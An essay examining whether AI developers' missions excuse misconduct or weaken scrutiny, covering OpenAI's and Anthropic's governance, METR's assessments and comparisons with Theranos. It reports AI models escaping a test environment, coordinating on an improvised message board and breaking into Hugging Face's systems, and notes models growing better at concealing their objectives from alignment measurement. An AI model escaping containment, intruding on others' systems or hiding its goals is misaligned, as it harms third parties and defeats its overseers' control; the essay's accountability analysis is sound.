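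Not For Private Gain (2026), the group behind the 2025 open letter against OpenAI's restructuring plan, relays this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance but also describes a serious failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the attack. As early as May, OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board but had not understood what this meant.

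Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff to help them oversee the company. In response to the incident, OpenAI promised new safeguards, slowed some of its training and assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published in October for the memorandum's first anniversary, is harsher. It is probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, because its writers mention a letter they sent Bonta in May 2026 and the coalition sent him one that month. The coalition is not neutral. It wants Bonta to reopen the deal, and in the Economic Security Project's press release about the letter, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it complains that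 the deal fails to protect billions of dollars in charitable assets. Charities have an interest in how OpenAI spends that money.

According to the report card, OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for a second independent director. The criticism is fair, because those nine directors are supposed to supervise themselves. But Bonta agreed to this arrangement, and OpenAI has kept to it.

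The report card also alleges "self-dealing". About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held shares. The coalition asked Bonta to investigate, as Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. No court has found that the shareholdings influenced the contract, but independent directors are there to examine this kind of conflict.

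In a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, law professor Lévesque compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. She concludes that despite their different structures, they all resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of AI, which forces developers to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

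The word "any" is too strong if Kolter's testimony is accurate, because delaying a model presumably costs money. Her general point is stronger, because OpenAI has moved from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company and then to one without a cap, and each step made it easier to raise capital.

### Guardians who answer to nobody?

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, has nearly the opposite worry. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) fear that people with the power to protect a mission, but no duty to investors, could do great damage to a business. They compare the AI developers with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission, and the board and Unilever later fought in court over sales in Israeli settlements.

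They think OpenAI is more exposed to this than Anthropic. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they point out that OpenAI's directors must ignore investors entirely on safety and security, and that the law does little to constrain them on other matters. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, covers the same paper but stresses that whatever protects investors from the guardians also weakens the mission. The filing Anthropic published five months later changed this a little, because outside shareholders can no longer outvote the founders.

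The directors of OpenAI's foundation owe legal duties to the mission and the public, and an attorney general can enforce those duties. But as Fried and Reiter point out, investors have little recourse if the committee blocks a safe and profitable model out of excessive caution.

Their argument can fit with the critics', because OpenAI's directors can have enormous formal power and still be too close to the company to use it. That power may also have practical limits. After the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he was back within five days. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote on the board. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the main threat to an AI company's mission may come from such groups rather than from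 traditional shareholders.

### A check or a reassurance?

OpenAI's retreat from its 2024 plan is good evidence that a binding mission can change what a company does. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it was a charity, and they would not have had that leverage over Google DeepMind or Theranos.

A duty to serve humanity would have done little to stop the fraud at Theranos, Enron or Wirecard, because the people in charge of checking those companies did not know the facts. If Theranos had been a public benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider patients' interests, but they would still have believed that the Edison ran the tests. OpenAI's committee has the same weakness if it learns about escaped models only when the company chooses to tell it.

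Anthropic's trustees somewhat resemble Theranos's directors. At the time of the filing they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can replace most of Anthropic's board, a power that George Shultz and his fellow directors lacked at Theranos. Like Shultz, though, they will probably depend on the company to tell them when something is wrong.

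A binding mission also reassures people more than a slogan does, even if no one enforces it, and that could do harm. Some of Theranos's investors did little checking because they assumed others had done it, and an official or a customer could easily assume the same about a trust or a safety committee.

Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". OpenAI may already have passed a small version of that test when its committee delayed two models, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI has not publicly said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

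## Can the stakes of AI excuse what a developer does?

An executive could be tempted to excuse a lie for the sake of a blood test that saves lives. Some AI developers think humanity's survival may depend on their work, and they could use that belief to excuse much more than a lie.

They argue, roughly, that no single company can prevent very powerful AI by staying out, because several companies and countries can build it. How well it goes will, in their view, depend on who builds it and how. A careful developer can improve the outcome, but only if it is at the front of the field, where it can study the most capable models and influence its rivals. They conclude that it should stay there even if that means doing things that would otherwise be wrong, such as speeding up a technology it considers dangerous.

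This argument is serious because, if its premises are true, a developer that quits on principle leaves the work to less careful people, and everyone else has to live with the result.

### What the developers say

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the company had to build advanced models itself to do safety research, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic admitted that this forced "a difficult trade-off", since safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the best.

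Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on influencing rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company makes its rivals copy its good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

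In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But it promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

A blunter version of the argument is "better us than someone worse". In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. OpenAI began that December. Amodei's main example of someone worse is an authoritarian state. Altman now warns about a few powerful companies controlling AI. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* links that warning to his rivalry with Amodei.

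In these statements, no developer claims a right to deceive anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI use the stakes to justify building the technology and competing hard, and they would have to go further to justify lying to investors or regulators. But an employee who wanted to hide a bad safety test result could justify it with nearly the same argument.

### What the numbers allow

If a developer's lead cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10 percent to 9.9, it saves on average 8 million of the 8 billion people alive.

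Most ordinary wrongs look small beside 8 million lives. For example, the court ordered Holmes to repay $452 million. When US government agencies weigh the costs of a regulation, they value preventing one death at very roughly $10 million. At that rate, the Theranos losses are equivalent to about 45 lives.

But a developer can't be sure that its lead helps, because the lead may push rivals to be more reckless. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that its lead cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 percent chance that its lead raises the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit is 60 percent of 8 million lives minus 40 percent of 8 million, or 1.6 million lives.

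| How sure the developer is that its lead cuts the risk | Expected effect of the lead |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 million lives saved |
| 60% | 1.6 million lives saved |
| 51% | 160,000 lives saved |
| 50% | None |
| 40% | 1.6 million lives lost |

The expected benefit stays large until the developer's confidence falls almost to 50 percent. A developer that was 50.001 percent sure would still expect to save 160 lives, enough to outweigh the Theranos losses more than three times over. By the same calculation, a developer that was 49.999 percent sure should give up its lead even if it had never told a lie. Nobody can measure this percentage, and the estimate comes from the developer, which profits from the lead.

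The calculation also overstates the benefit of misconduct, because it attributes the whole benefit of the lead to a single act. One lie might make only a small difference to whether the developer stays ahead. But even if the lie accounted for a thousandth of the benefit at 60 percent, it would be worth 1,600 lives.

People defend Anthropic with numbers like these. Roger Dearnaley does so in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He supposes that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60 percent if someone else does, and concludes that stopping alone would be "a bad bet".

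Dearnaley's difference of 20 percentage points is worth 1.6 billion lives, but only if Anthropic wins the race. If it has a one-in-three chance of winning, staying in the race adds only about 7 points. Anthropic's presence could cancel that gain by speeding up the race enough to lower everybody's chance of success by 7 points. Another commenter guesses that Amodei puts the risk below 1 percent if his company wins, which would nearly double the difference. No existing data can settle which estimate is closer.

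### Honesty and trust

Many people would say that honesty is a constraint, meaning a rule that holds even when breaking it would do more good. Most of them would still lie to a murderer about where his victim was hiding, so a developer could reply that preventing extinction is an even better reason to make an exception. But the murderer is a brief emergency that anyone else would recognise. A developer that believes humanity is in danger believes it during every funding round and every safety review, so if high stakes were enough to suspend the rule, the developer would never have to follow it.

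Lying could also defeat the developer's own purpose. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if AI safety proves practically unsolvable, its job will be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can prevent dangerous development. Governments would have little reason to believe the alarm if they had already caught the company lying about its revenue or its tests. A developer can't rely on a lie staying hidden, because people who lie usually expect to get away with it, even those who get caught, and the leading developers have far more employees to keep quiet than Theranos did.

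This objection is strongest against outright lies. It is weaker against exaggeration and selective silence, which are harder to expose and easier for a developer to defend as discretion.

### Who supplies the estimate?

In *Anthropic*, a page of his notes, Andy Matuschak finds *Core views* unpersuasive because it does not discuss anyone's incentives. He writes that founders, funders and employees all have strong reasons to speed up, so a claim that they will resist needs a long justification. Anthropic did concede in *Core views* that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but it was referring to its forecast of rapid progress. The concession applies at least as well to the company's belief that its presence makes AI safer.

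Developers know more about their models than their critics do, and even a biased estimate can be right, so it makes sense to ask for their estimates. But that is a poor reason to let them make the final decision. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that governments should be able to block dangerous training and releases, because this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Amodei also wants governments to have this power, which suggests that he does not want his own estimate of the risks to settle the matter.

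In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) uses OpenAI's mission to explain its spending. He writes that buying huge amounts of computing power on a relatively small revenue may look "weird", but that a belief in universal prosperity drives it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that these principles also serve as a rationale for OpenAI's business moves. Altman may well believe what he wrote, but a company that cared only about dominating its market might buy the same computers, so the purchases are weak evidence of his motives. In the same post, he accepts that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny".

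### The race and the empire

Each developer's reasoning also changes what the others do. Amodei admits that leading "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can still set a good example from second place, although less powerfully. If so, the case for leading is weaker than the case for staying close to the lead.

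When several developers accept the argument, each sees the others as proof that AI is coming anyway. They can all be sincere and still produce a race that none of them wants. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

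In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao compares AI developers to colonial empires, which took land and labour while claiming to bring progress. In her account, AI companies take writers' and artists' work without permission and use poorly paid workers, including Kenyans who sorted through violent and sexual text for OpenAI. She writes that each company says it has to grow stronger because a worse empire might win. She thinks the mission works well as a justification because it is so vague that leaders can reinterpret it whenever they need to.

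Hao also disputes that this kind of AI was inevitable. She argues that OpenAI chose to pursue ever larger models and that its success led others to do the same. Anthropic's history gives her some support. According to *Core views*, its founding team had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI, so the people who later said that rapid progress was likely had done a lot to bring it about. But her point matters less now than it would have in 2019, because several American and Chinese companies can build such models, and the others would carry on if any one of them stopped.

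Her comparison with empires is an interpretation, and low pay is not in itself misconduct. But the comparison draws attention to who bears the burden of a developer's lead, which the calculation leaves out. Those people, such as the Kenyan workers, are often not the ones who decided that the lead was worth having.

### Does the mission ever cost the company anything?

A large sacrifice for a mission is evidence that a company's leaders believe in it, because leaders who used it only as cover would avoid giving up much. A small sacrifice is weaker evidence, because leaders may make it to gain a reputation for caution, which is commercially valuable. Leaders who sincerely believe in a mission can still use it to justify misconduct to themselves. The jurors who convicted Holmes accepted that she believed in her technology.

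Anthropic has made some real sacrifices. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply chain risk. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

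Anthropic has also weakened a commitment that might have become very expensive. In 2023 it promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise as a unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would not help if its competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic was again arguing from the stakes, this time to release itself from a rule meant to limit what that argument could justify.

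OpenAI too has removed a restraint, its cap on investors' returns. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier statement of the company's strategy, had presented the cap as a safeguard against releasing something catastrophically dangerous for profit. It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by its promise to help a rival. Altman left the promise out of his principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the promise was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June.

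#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

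Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. But the estimate only covers how much safer the delay makes the world, and the company could still be sacrificing a lot for it.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay would prevent a costly accident, or they may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Either way, Amodei did not have to face angry shareholders. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had just raised $81 billion by selling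 shares.

Another commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. To rule this out, an outsider would need to see the company's earlier schedule and how it used its computers.

The other measures look harder to fake. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior staff who lead work on making its models more capable. Skilled researchers are scarce, so reassigning them is probably a bigger sacrifice than delaying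 one training run.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future ones. Lifland's median estimate is that keeping this up as AI progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. By Lifland's estimates, the wait would matter more than the six-week postponement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result is not independent confirmation.

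The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) regards the 14 days as almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. If he is right about the danger, this is a strong objection to the policy, but it casts less doubt on Amodei's sincerity, because Amodei thinks AI development is less dangerous than Häggström does.

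Before the share sale, David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, proposed a harder test: whether Anthropic would delay it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers of commercial competition but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic could answer that it needed the money to stay at the frontier of AI. But that answer could justify almost any profitable decision, so it can't show that the mission ever outweighs profit.

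#### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI's clearest sacrifices followed accidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI also says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Altman said that month that the shift towards safety would be worthwhile because it would maintain confidence in American developers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A company that cared only about its reputation could have made the same decision after such an embarrassment.

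On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that nobody pass a limit without showing that sufficient safeguards are in place. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

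Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. This is reasonable if the developers are trapped in a race, but it also lets OpenAI endorse a limit without adopting one on its own. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Until they name a limit, nobody can tell whether it would stop OpenAI from building anything it had planned.

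## Are AI developers scrutinised less because of their missions?

At Theranos, the mission made some employees slower to object, led directors to vouch for a machine they had not examined, and gave reporters a story that felt complete. If AI developers' missions have the same effect, those companies will face fewer hard questions than an equally large software company that doesn't claim to protect humanity. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, but employees, investors and reporters have all had occasion to question OpenAI and Anthropic, and how they acted is useful evidence.

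### Why OpenAI's staff backed Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Within four days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Most of them can't have known what he had supposedly concealed, so their support looks a lot like faith in a leader.

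But both sides thought they were defending the mission. The employees accused the directors of not caring enough about it, and of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with it. A mission to benefit all of humanity is too broad to settle which side was right.

The employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Someone who signed may have trusted Altman, wanted to sell shares, feared for the company, or not wanted to be among the few who refused. Employees of a company with no mission would have had the same reasons, so the letter is weak evidence that the mission protected him.

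Altman's 2013 remark that the most successful founders want to create something closer to a religion than a company is also weak evidence, because he was writing about start-ups in general, two years before OpenAI existed. Holmes discouraged objections much more directly in her speech to her own staff about building a religion.

Mira Murati's case is more troubling. She was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, became interim chief executive when the board dismissed Altman, and signed the letter demanding his return. In May 2026, lawyers at Musk's trial played a video of her sworn testimony. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. She also said that by autumn 2023 he had not always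 been candid with her, and that he had undermined her and set executives against one another.

Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous complaint, but no court has decided whether Murati's account is right. The jury had to decide only whether Musk had sued in time. Murati also runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. If she is right, a chief executive gave a false reason for avoiding a safety check, which would be much more serious than exaggerating a mission. But in her account, Altman justified avoiding the check by citing the lawyers, not humanity's future.

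Her signature on the letter suggests that people can have specific doubts about a leader and still help keep him in office. She may have believed OpenAI would fall apart without him.

### Dissent in the mission's name

Other employees have used the mission as a reason to object. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI the same spring, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such terms after they became public, and he kept the shares.

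Those agreements restrained criticism more directly than belief in the mission did. Theranos also used confidentiality agreements and legal threats against former staff, and an employer with no noble purpose could do the same.

Many current employees have doubts as well. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at and around the two companies. These sources said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of leading developers said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks are, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

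OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

So much dissent is hard to reconcile with the "cultic" start-up described by Bort and Wiklund, in which disagreement counts as a lack of commitment. But much of the public dissent agrees with what the chief executives themselves say. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment research, quoting an essay by his own chief executive, wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The employees who asked in July for a coordinated slowdown blamed competition rather than their employers. Accusing one's own executives of betraying the mission takes more courage, and the employees who said something like that to Mills did so anonymously.

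The missions seem to encourage AI developers' employees to discuss danger more than they discourage it. A company that recruits people by telling them AI could be catastrophic should expect them to worry about it. It is less clear that their worries change what the company builds, since employees can complain freely and still train the next model.

### What investors read

Unlike Theranos, which never gave its investors audited accounts, Anthropic had to publish audited accounts and a long description of its risks before it could sell shares to the public. It put its mission on the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that American companies make before a first share sale. The opening pages also carry a standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not judged whether the document was accurate or adequate.

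Anthropic used about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing to describe threats to its business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that people inside the company also worry that AI could endanger humanity. Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine the work meant to control it. Anthropic added that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

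Anthropic's investors could read detailed accounts of how its models might fail. Holmes gave investors no comparable information about Theranos's Edison machine, and falsely reassured those who asked how it might fail.

Critics still found the filing inadequate. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it covers the risks to shareholders at length but contains little about the risks to everyone else, which he wants AI companies to describe in a second prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. These complaints are partly fair, but a share prospectus is meant to inform investors about the risks to their money.

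Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest on record, and the shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but *Fortune* reported that by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it.

Anthropic already had tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so these investors might have wanted a stake without being impressed by the mission. The mission may even have put some buyers off, because the directors have to weigh it against shareholders' returns.

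Investors also have little financial reason to examine the safety claims that matter most. Someone who holds $10,000 of Anthropic shares can lose at most $10,000 on those shares, whether a rival takes the company's customers or one of its models causes a global disaster. They will therefore study the competition carefully and may treat the warnings about extinction as boilerplate. This gap in scrutiny would exist without any mission, though a reputation for caution could make it feel less worrying.

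### What reporters ask

Altman runs one of the most famous companies in the world, and its mission to benefit humanity has not shielded him from scrutiny. The press has been much harder on him than it was on Holmes at the height of her fame. The *New Yorker*, which profiled Holmes with some awe in 2014, published an investigation of Altman in April 2026 under a headline about whether he could be trusted. Harrison Dupré calls it remarkable and says Altman's alleged dishonesty is widely discussed.

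Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that such attention can help executives even when it is unfriendly, because people are then discussing their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. She wrote this in October, a week after Altman's television interview with CNBC, during what she called a media blitz.

When a company says it exists to protect humanity, reporters naturally want to know whether its leader means it. Reporters who cover a mining company are more likely to ask how many miners died last year than whether the chief executive cares about them. If Aronoff is right, the AI developers' missions have shifted scrutiny to their leaders' sincerity, which nobody can verify, more than they have reduced scrutiny overall.

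But an executive's honesty also matters for regulation, at least while officials depend on companies to report their own problems. Murati's testimony was about both Altman's character and whether a model went through a safety review. Coverage of incidents has also led to official attention. METR's *Updates*, a list of the research group's publications, includes written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate in September about an attack by OpenAI's models on another company.

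### Trade secrets and safety secrets

Theranos protected itself by calling awkward answers trade secrets, as Cheung and Parloff both found when they asked about its technology. Anthropic also withholds information from the public, for a reason that sounds nobler.

The best-documented case involves METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. In the autumn of 2026 it published several assessments of Anthropic, and it had much more access for the November assessments than for the October one.

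#### The October review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. They worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

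Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

#### The November assessment

METR next examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to find out what each one might do.

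METR had far more access this time. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on how Anthropic divided its computing power, and forecasts of a future model's abilities. METR called the access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

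METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

The public could read this conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have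 to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic had stated publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version that METR read was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

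The public statement was consistent with the calculation, since 1.97 is below 2, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real number was lower. But the public version was more reassuring than the private one. Holmes went much further when she told investors that the minilab was already testing patients, which was false on any reading of the evidence. Anthropic's sentence is closer to the careful wording that Parloff complained about, although nobody has shown that the company meant to mislead.

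The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for accelerated research, meant as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

On 10 November, five days after METR published this review, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have prompted the announcement, or the company's lawyers may have wanted the question settled before the share sale.

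METR's earlier criticism apparently had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

#### How far the comparison goes

Theranos and Anthropic gave similar reasons for secrecy. Holmes told one investor that a leak could let competitors crush Theranos. Anthropic says that a leak could speed up its competitors, which it considers dangerous for everyone. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive matters. The mission makes commercial secrecy harder to criticise, because anyone who demands the evidence seems to be asking for a more dangerous race.

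No outside organisation had validated Theranos's Edison when investors relied on it, whereas METR's staff saw the evidence that Anthropic withheld, could tell readers that it existed, and published a less reassuring conclusion than the company's. If Anthropic had been using secrecy mainly to avoid embarrassment, it would probably have first removed the criticisms from the October review, which revealed much less about how to build a model than the withheld evidence did.

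*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. Amodei had promised that month to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of an employee, and had compared them to the officials who supervise banks from the inside. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to give up an audit.

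METR's later findings count against the idea that it is too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it. The objection that METR lacks authority is much stronger, because a bank supervisor can punish a bank that refuses to hand over its records, while METR can only publish a complaint. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026, which should help with staffing but can't give it legal powers.

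A government could get the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's rivals. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions because he thinks there would be no report without them, but he wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Theranos offers a precedent. Its claims of trade secrecy worked on a job applicant and a magazine writer, but they did not stop federal inspectors from entering its laboratory and finding out what was wrong.

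### What outsiders can test

No leading AI developer could pretend for years, as Theranos did, that its main product worked. Theranos patients could not tell whether a result was wrong without paying another laboratory, whereas someone who asks Claude or ChatGPT to write a program can run it. Customers do this all day, and rival developers test one another's models as soon as they come out. Outsiders can even check some of what unreleased models have done. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and a computer could verify every step of the proof.

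The developers also publish accounts of their own failures. In July 2026 OpenAI described its models' attack on Hugging Face as an "unprecedented cyber incident". *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the escaped models had reached a live production database. One of the models was so new that OpenAI had not yet disclosed it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, supported the account and called it "mind-blowing" that the models had done all this autonomously.

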